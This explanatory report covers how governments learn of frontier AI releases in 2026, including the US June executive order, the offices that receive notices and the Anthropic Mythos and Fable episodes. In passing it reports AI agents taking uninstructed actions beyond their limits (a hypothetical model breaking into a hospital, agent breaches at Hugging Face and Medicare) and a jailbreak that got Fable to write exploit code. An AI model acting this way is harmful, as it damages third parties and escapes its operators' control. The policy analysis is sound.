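# Telling governments before a frontier AI release, and making sure the right offices hear

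## What is a release notice, and who in government receives it?

A release notice is a message from an artificial intelligence developer telling a public body about a model before making it available outside the company. The models are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which only a few companies build, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some laws and codes impose a notification duty, which requires a developer to tell a named body something by a set time but does not by itself require the body's consent.

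Governments turned to the subject in 2026 mostly because of computer security. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both the people who maintain the software and anyone who wants to break into it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 it saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for seeing such models early.

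### One model, four procedures

In public debate, people tend to confuse release notices, pre-release access, permits and incident notices. Suppose a company in San Francisco has trained a model, Heron, that can find unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks on them. The company plans to start selling Heron on 1 March.

If the company owes only a release notice, it writes to a named office on, say, 30 January. The letter gives the planned release date, describes the model and perhaps reports the company's own results on cyber tests. Sending it meets the company's obligation. Officials may then ask questions, warn colleagues and start to prepare, but they may not run Heron or delay its release. They know only what the company knows and chose to write down, so they will miss anything its tests missed.

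Pre-release access means the company lets officials try the model themselves. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The company would give the testers an account and documentation, and it might supply a version of Heron with most of its safeguards off. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before a release, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Those evaluators may work for the developer or for an outside firm, so a company can follow the recommendation without giving officials access. Officials who do get access can check the company's claims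 and report what they find, but the company still decides when to release the model.

Under a permit system, the company would no longer control that date. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in Congress on 10 November 2026 that would come close to creating such a system. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If submitted on 30 January, Heron might have to wait until 31 March. The June order gives no agency this power, because section 3(c) bars anyone from reading it as authority for mandatory licensing,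 preclearance or permits. Just Security interpreted that clause as the end of a proposal then circulating in Washington for "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States.

Several American writers think the government has a permit system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June scheme a de facto preapproval regime because the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and had apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reached much the same view after the administration applied export controls to Fable and Mythos.

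These cases are good evidence of what the government can do, but weaker evidence of what a notice is. Export-control law predates the order, and officials could have used it against a model nobody had told them about. But a company deciding whether to volunteer a notice will consider every power the recipient has. If the recipient can stop the sale, some companies will probably send the notice later or put less in it.

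An incident notice concerns something that has already gone wrong. Suppose that in April a customer uses Heron to test one company's network and Heron, without being told to, breaks into a hospital's. The developer must then work out whom to tell and how fast. According to Kodama and Chen, California's law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU Code, the limits range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Officials who get the report can warn other likely victims and help contain the damage. California can fine a large developer that fails to report. News of the OpenAI breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, falls into this category.

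In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies define a "control incident" as significant *uninstructed* action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set. If an attacker had slipped hidden instructions to Heron, the break-in would fall outside this definition, even though the harm to the hospital would be the same. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They ask companies to make legally required reports first and then to share details of incidents and near-misses voluntarily.

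An incident notice can also arrive before a release notice. If Heron had broken into the hospital during the company's own tests in January, officials might have learned of the model's existence from the report of the break-in.

### The operational channel and the policy channel

A notice can reach a government through two channels. The operational channel consists of the offices that test models, defend networks and respond to incidents, such as evaluation institutes, cyber agencies and departmental security teams. The policy channel consists of the offices that set policy and answer for it publicly, namely ministers, heads of government and their staff.

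- CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models under voluntary agreements and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center recently took the longer name in that title.
- The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects military and intelligence networks. Under the June order its director decides, with the help of classified tests, which models are "covered frontier models", those with cyber capabilities strong enough to bring them within the voluntary scheme.
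- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defends the networks of civilian federal agencies, which must follow its directives, and helps hospitals, utilities and local governments to defend theirs.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates the agencies. The NSA's director consults its head before designating a model.
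- The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, decides which technologies companies need a licence to send abroad.
- AISI tests leading systems together with their developers, to find and fix weaknesses before wide use, as the minister Kanishka Narayan explained in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.
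- The EU AI Office, within the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and receives reports of serious incidents from the companies that have signed the Code.

The channels are divided by function, but some of these bodies belong to both. CAISI tests models, which is operational work, and also represents US interests abroad against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, which is policy work. The NSA tests models and then makes a decision with policy consequences. The EU AI Office receives incident reports and supervises the companies that send them. The export-control bureau fits neither definition well because it does not test models, defend networks, or set the government's AI policy, yet it may have more power over a release than any other office on the list.

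The offices' roles also change. Lawfare observed that the June order placed the review of models in the security establishment rather than the civilian standards office that had run the government's evaluations until then. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two former officials who said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the center's findings. Others expected the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. Its budget is about $10 million a year, an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The effect on the routing of notices is hard to predict. Reporting to the White House could get a warning from CAISI to the policy channel quickly, but it wouldn't help a hospital unless someone also told CISA.

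Companies meanwhile hear from both channels. On 16 October, the agencies behind the October practices asked companies to send voluntary incident reports to CAISI and a new center at the NSA. The same day, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that a new White House task force had also told AI companies to report incidents.

### What the time is for

Early notice of a model lets three groups start work sooner. People who run computer systems can look for flaws and patch them. Those who respond to attacks can arrange staff, write instructions and tell hospitals or utilities what to expect. Ministers and their advisers can decide whether departments should use the model, whether to warn the public and what to ask of the company. Semafor says the real use of the US scheme is to give the government a head start, which could be valuable for attack as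 well as defence. An agency that hopes to exploit a flaw has a reason not to tell the people who would fix it.

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor users, close accounts or withdraw it. These safeguards are possible with a closed model because it stays on the developer's own computers. AISI treats this lag as preparation time because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get the same skills without the safeguards.

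Z.ai, a Chinese company, released one of the two, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must combine many steps into a whole attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. These gaps led to the estimate of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

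Patching takes up some of that time. In a study of more than 13,000 organisations by the telecommunications company Verizon, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

Heron shows how the numbers combine. Let $L$ be the days from its release until attackers have an equally skilled model without safeguards, $N$ the days of notice before the release, and $P$ the days it takes to install a patch. The time left for everything else is

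$$L + N - P$$

and "everything else" is a lot: finding the flaws, writing the patches and getting word to the people who must install them. With months of 30 days and $P = 43$, the results are as follows.

| When attackers have Heron's skills without safeguards | No notice | 30 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of release | −43 days | −13 days |
| 4 months after release | 77 days | 107 days |
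| 7 months after release | 167 days | 197 days |

In the first row, attackers get around Heron's safeguards immediately, and a month's notice is too short even to deploy a patch that already exists. The argument for notice is strongest in the second row, where notice adds almost 40% to the time available. When defenders already have seven months, an extra 30 days helps them less, though they could still use it.

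The table gives an optimistic picture of defence, because half of all patches take longer than the median. Verizon also found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit. An extra month does little to help organisations that won't install the patch.

The estimate of $L$ is less certain. AISI considers its network simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks, and does not claim that open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule. A later joint test by AISI and CAISI suggests that they may take longer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. So the window after a big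 jump may be longer than 4 to 7 months, even if the gap had been narrowing before the jump.

A bare notice also gives defenders time but does not identify what they need to fix. An official who reads that Heron finds flaws in common software does not learn which flaws. Someone has to run the model to find out, which is why the June order pairs early access for the government with early access for "trusted partners", organisations that receive a covered model before the general public.

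All of this assumes that the notice goes straight to the people who can use it. Suppose instead that Heron's developer writes to a White House adviser on 30 January and the adviser tells nobody at CISA. The company has given its 30 days' notice, but CISA and every hospital that relies on it are in the "No notice" column. How can a notice sent on time fail to reach the office that needs it, and what would get it there?

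## What does the US federal government ask to be told before a release?

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires AI developers to tell the federal government about a model before releasing it. The government came closest to requiring this in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defense. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training, or intended to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies above the threshold had to describe their training plans, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the model's weights, which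 are the numbers a thief would need to copy to run the model.

In September 2024, Commerce's export-control bureau proposed making these reports quarterly. Companies would have listed the training they were doing or expected to begin within six months. The bureau never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists the orders that followed, including one promoting AI exports and one directing agencies to challenge state AI laws. The firm considers the June 2026 order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

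The reporting duty under Biden would have worked poorly as notice of a release because it applied to training. A company could report a training run in spring and sell the model in winter without having to tell anyone the release date. But a developer could tell from its own computing records whether it had to report, and it knew which department to report to. Under the June 2026 order, a developer can't be sure of either.

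### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the federal government invites developers to give it access to a model. It does not separately ask for notice, but officials learn through that process that the model exists. The steps below follow section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register.

The government first had to develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (through the NSA's director), and the Secretary of Homeland Security (through CISA's director) had 60 days to do both. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's assistant for science and technology, and the Commerce Secretary (through the director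 of NIST).

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous. It follows a sentence about setting the threshold, so it could mean the choice of threshold, which happens once or occasionally, or the designation of each model. Most commentators assume it covers each model, and the drafters probably meant that. If it covers only the choice of threshold, the director would not have to consult anyone about Heron, the imaginary model that finds and exploits flaws in common software.

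To find out whether Heron might qualify, its developer would have to ask the government. The same three officials had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can "engage the Federal Government" about models still under development. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide how much a company learns about the test. Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public, which can usually comment on a federal standard, gets no chance to comment on these criteria.

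The developer knows that Heron can write working attacks, but it has to decide whether to notify the government without knowing what the threshold is. A careful company will ask, but one that underestimates its own model may not. The order has no penalty for staying silent and doesn't assign any office to look for unreported models. Foreign companies have a further reason to hesitate. Ropes & Gray pointed out that handing a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in a developer's home country.

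If Heron qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order has no list of eligible organisations or procedure for joining. Ropes & Gray expected the choice of partners to matter commercially, since some companies would get the most capable models before their competitors.

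Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, governs only how officials may read "this section". Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, including Commerce's power over exports. Ten days after the order was signed, Commerce applied export controls to two Anthropic models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls these controls a stark contradiction of the order. They do conflict with the order's spirit, but the text of section 5 left the government free to impose them.

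Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. If an agency mishandled Heron, neither the developer nor a hospital that nobody had warned could sue on the basis of the order.

### Thirty days before what?

Trump had planned to sign a version of the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last moment. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the order by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former chief AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

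The draft order would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days, which the signed order cut to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. An editor's note in Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the shorter window a minor win for the industry and doubted that Sacks had gained much from the delay.

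BGR noticed one other difference between the May draft and the signed order. The draft had the officials designing the benchmark consult the director of NIST directly, while the order has them consult the Commerce Secretary "through" that director. The advice now formally comes from a cabinet member rather than a technical office. The same NIST staff may still write it, but a politically appointed secretary has a say in what it contains.

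When the 30 days end matters more, and published accounts disagree about it. Much of the press put the end at the public release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) said the government would get access up to 30 days before models "are released more broadly". Fortune (2026) and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a summary for universities, also described submission before public release. BGR and Ropes & Gray read the clause as ending the period when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners.

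The lawyers and lobbyists are right about the text. Section 3(b)(ii) allows up to 30 days of access before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". That phrase was not a slip in the final edit, because Lennett quotes the same words from the May draft, where the limit was 90 days. The official White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave reporters little help because it omits the 30 days.

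The two readings can give quite different dates for when government access begins. Suppose Heron's developer plans to release the model publicly on 1 March and give banks and utilities access from 1 February. If the government takes its full 30 days before the banks and utilities get the model, its access begins on 2 January, 58 days before the public release. If the 30 days run up to the public release, its access begins on 30 January, only two days before the banks and utilities get the model.

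In general, if the government has the model for $G$ days and the partners then have it for $T$ days before the public does, officials first see it

$$G + T$$

days before the public release. The order caps $G$ at 30 and does not mention $T$. So nobody can work out from the order alone how long before a public release the government will see a model. If the developer gives no partners early access, $T$ is zero and the press version comes out right, since the partners get the model on the same day as everybody else.

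Thirty days is the maximum under the order's "up to" wording, so a company that gave officials access only on the last afternoon would still comply. Anyone who expects a month to prepare is relying on the developer's goodwill, or on a minimum that the agencies may have set in the framework they wrote afterwards. That framework might also measure the period from a different point. Semafor reported in August that the government was asking laboratories to submit their most powerful models 30 days before releasing them, which could describe the framework or could be the usual shorthand for the order.

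### Does anyone have to pass the news on?

The order does not name an office for developers to contact. Under it, developers "engage the Federal Government" and provide "the Federal Government" with access. Heron's developer could write to the NSA, CISA or a White House adviser and reasonably believe that it had done what the order invites. The order also does not require an office that hears about a model to tell any other office.

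Several offices would still hear of some models through routine work. The table shows where the order gives the main offices a role, including in the "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", a voluntary arrangement with industry to find software flaws and distribute patches.

| Office | Designing the benchmark and framework | Designating a model | Forming the clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Shares the lead | Decides | Advises |
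| CISA | Shares the lead | Advises | Advises |
| Treasury | Shares the lead | No role | Leads |
| National Cyber Director | Advises | Advises | Advises |
| President's science and technology assistant | Advises | Advises | No role |
| Commerce, through NIST | Advises | No role | No role |

The consultation requirement in the middle column is the closest the order comes to a forwarding duty. If the NSA's director has to consult CISA before designating Heron, CISA will learn about Heron. But the order sets no deadline for the consultation, so it could happen on day 2 or day 29. It might never happen if the NSA's staff decided early that Heron fell below the threshold and stopped there. Heron would still be able to break into hospitals, perhaps a little less well than a covered model, and the officials who help hospitals might not hear about it.

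Section 2 requires CISA to issue directives that help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA needs to know that a model exists before it can arrange access to it. The clearinghouse becomes involved later. Once somebody has used Heron to find a flaw, the clearinghouse can check the flaw and help to get a patch out. The order does not make Heron's arrival a reason to alert the clearinghouse.

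The confidentiality terms, however, could make it harder for agencies to share what they learn. Access comes with "use, and nondisclosure requirements", and a company will want few people to know about an unreleased product. Depending on the wording, an NSA analyst who wanted to warn a colleague at the health department might first need the developer's permission.

The order does not mention CAISI, and the center's parent, the Commerce Department, has no role in designating models. Yet the department had announced CAISI's latest testing agreements four weeks before the order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Hadas Gold of CNN reported that the agreements also let CAISI study models after launch, and that the center had already completed more than 40 evaluations. A company that gives CAISI an unreleased model has told at least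 one federal office about it, but the order leaves open whether access for CAISI counts as access for "the Federal Government" and whether CAISI must tell the NSA what it has received.

Officials may well share such news without a rule, since they work on the same problem and the order's opening section calls for coordinated action across departments. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, the agencies may have kept their existing contacts and written them down. Informal sharing works as long as the people involved know one another and have time to call. The framework could make sharing dependable by naming a mailbox and listing the offices to copy in, but only people who have read it know whether it does.

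### The framework that the White House kept to itself

The agencies finished the framework on time. A White House official told Axios on 3 August that it was complete, but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's sources said that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. The two accounts are consistent if the three companies had read an early version but not the finished one.

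On the day of the briefing, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only participating companies would get the details. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view.

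A group of senators wrote to the administration asking for information. On 9 September, 28 organisations sent a joint letter urging the White House to publish its AI framework, according to a statement from one of the groups behind it (Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Ashley Gold, 2026) quotes the letter's central claim that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process". The signatories came from both the left and the right, so opposition to the secrecy was not limited to the president's opponents.

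Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Center for American Progress feared political favouritism. It gave a hypothetical example in which an administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this. Critics could cite the order's stated aims against such a choice, but only if they found out about it.

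Stan's complaint matters more for notice. Meta and Nvidia have both released open-weight models and were on AI Now's list, so the gap is mostly among smaller developers. Suppose one of them trains a model as capable as Heron and plans to publish the weights. Early warning would be especially valuable because nobody can recall published weights. But the developer may not know which office to contact, how far ahead, or what will happen to the model once officials have it. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

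The White House has made little public argument for keeping the framework private. The official told Axios only that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. A stronger argument, for at least part of the material, is that a company that knew the benchmark questions could train a model to score just under the threshold. Disclosing the questions would also show foreign intelligence services which skills the NSA fears, and perhaps which it has not thought to test. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but proposes pairing secret tests with a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether they are under review.

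Semafor's technology columnist doubted that the White House was hiding much. He thought the science of testing these models, which he compared to aviation in the 1920s, was too young for there to be a settled method to hide. He agreed, though, that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and noted that governments do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods. If he is right about the science, a published framework might have been out of date within months, and small developers might have relied on instructions that the agencies had already abandoned.

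Neither argument gives much reason to withhold an address. A foreign spy would gain almost nothing from knowing which NSA mailbox receives notices, how many days before a release they are due, or whether CISA gets a copy. As Axios pointed out, the order already classifies the benchmark but not the framework. There are exceptions, such as the security arrangements for holding unreleased models, which would interest anyone hoping to steal one, but an official could cut those pages and publish the rest.

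Secrecy may also slow notice to allies. One of Conner's open questions is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. A company that wanted Britain's AISI to see Heron early could check the terms it had agreed to. AISI would have no copy of those terms, so it might not know why a company had stopped sending it models.

### The Accord, the task force and the bills

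On 29 September the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord could lead to future regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies committed to having an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to having internal control standards and holding a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. Under these commitments, information about a dangerous model would go to an auditor the company hires and to a committee of its own board. None of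 the commitments names a federal office that should be told about the model before a release.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, could change that. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces his announcement. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. The heads of CISA, the NSA and CAISI are not among its four leaders, so a developer who told only the task force would be using the policy channel.

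The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton's public remarks have mostly concerned incident notices. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he wants a timely and comprehensive reporting process and that the task force is considering making it mandatory. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. He also spoke of a dialogue with companies in which, at each step, "the government is informed", without holding developers back. That could grow into a release notice, but so far it is only a remark in a television interview, and he did not say which part of the government he meant.

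Most of the bills before Congress in December are also about incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require certain incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests for coverage. Training must have used more than $100 million worth of computing, and a company that provides the system to others must have taken in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An unreleased model has brought in no money, so the bill could not require notice before its release. The bill also leaves out incidents during structured testing. That probably excludes the OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, even though the sponsors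 introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) returns to the measure that Biden used and covers only developers training models above $10^{26}$ operations. Much of the dispute about the bill concerns state laws. As introduced in July, it would stop states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Which version advances therefore matters a great deal to developers who already owe reports to a state.

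Two bills deal more directly with who gets told. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill of November would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before deployment, which at least gives them a definite recipient. The AI Incident Reporting Act, unlike the June order, includes a duty to pass information on. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. This duty covers only Congress and applies only after something has gone wrong, so it would not get a warning to CISA, but it does show that legislators can write a forwarding duty in a sentence or two.

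Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring sees openings for legislation in both parties' interest in frontier-model safety, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trump has resisted anything he thinks could slow the industry, and he can veto what Congress passes. Lieu wants his bill passed before the present Congress ends in early January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

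## Who in Washington was told, and who acted, in the 2026 model releases?

Anthropic and OpenAI had to work out for themselves whom to tell about the models they released between April and June 2026, because no statute was in force and there was no federal framework until August. The public knows about those conversations mostly from the companies' own posts and from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Many of these accounts were given during a dispute, so they are most useful where the two sides agree.

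### Claude Mythos Preview, April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Anthropic (2026) named the Linux Foundation and ten companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, as launch partners, but no government agency.

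Anthropic was on poor terms with the government at the time. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March a judge blocked enforcement of his directive, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsmax.

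Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials, including at CISA and CAISI, on Mythos's offensive and defensive capabilities before the launch. If so, the operational channel had notice before the public did. How useful that was to CISA depends on how far ahead of the launch the briefing came.

Reports name different agencies as users of the model. The Pentagon was among Glasswing's participants, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*. CyberScoop reported that the NSA received the model for offensive cyber operations. It called the model Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not launch until June, so it may have meant the April preview. Neither report lists CISA, the agency that helps hospitals and utilities, among the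 users. CISA may have known what Mythos could do without being able to try it on their software.

The White House held its own meeting on 17 April, between Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It seems to have happened because the government wanted the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported the day before that the two sides were discussing using the model in federal agencies. Even officials who disliked Anthropic thought its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands. A White House official told the Associated Press that any new technology would need a period of technical evaluation before the government used it.

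It is unclear whether CISA or CAISI had passed on what Anthropic told them. By 17 April it hardly mattered, since Wiles could have read about Mythos in the newspapers. When a reporter asked Trump about the meeting that day, he said he had no idea whether there had been one. His answer is weak evidence that news wasn't being passed on, because a president doesn't follow all of his chief of staff's appointments.

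Nobody in government restricted Mythos Preview in April, and the trouble began when Anthropic added partners. On 2 June, 9to5Mac (2026) reported, Anthropic said it was extending Glasswing to about 150 new organisations after weeks of collaboration with the US government and others. But according to the Washington Post, as summarised in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to add, and then disclosed that roughly 50 others already had access. One of those was apparently a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration believed had ties to China. Anthropic withdrew that company's access, but the White House had already threatened export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

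On this account, Anthropic gave notice, but its list of who had the model was incomplete. An incomplete list can do more damage than no list, because officials who have seen it think they know everyone who has the model.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and only Glasswing's members had access to it. Reports that date "Mythos" to April refer to the earlier preview.

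The government appears to have known that the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified officials of the planned date several times and that they had not objected. The government's side partly confirms this. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the June order, which they could have done only if they knew about it. But Trump had signed the order just a week earlier, so the test case had no written procedure, and a 30-day review starting from the signature would have ended in July.

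It is harder to establish whether an agency had tested the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, Britain's AISI, private firms and its own staff had red-teamed Fable's safeguards, or attacked them to find weak points, in the weeks before the launch. It put their combined effort at thousands of hours. The company did not name the American agency, and the government's share of those hours could be small.

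CAISI is the office most likely to have seen Fable by 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and found them extraordinarily strong. This does not prove that they had early access, because they could have tested the original safeguards after the release. The same post lists the offices Anthropic had worked with over the previous ten weeks, while the government developed its approach to the June order: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, Commerce and "relevant national security agencies". CISA may belong to the last group, but Anthropic did not name it.

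So some part of the government almost certainly had notice, and some part had probably tested the safeguards. Neither fact protected the release.

On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the warning, and a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios counted at least five other companies that called officials that evening or the next morning.

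Senior officials took up the warning. Those who spoke with Amodei on Friday included Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a Politico report relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. Lutnick's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

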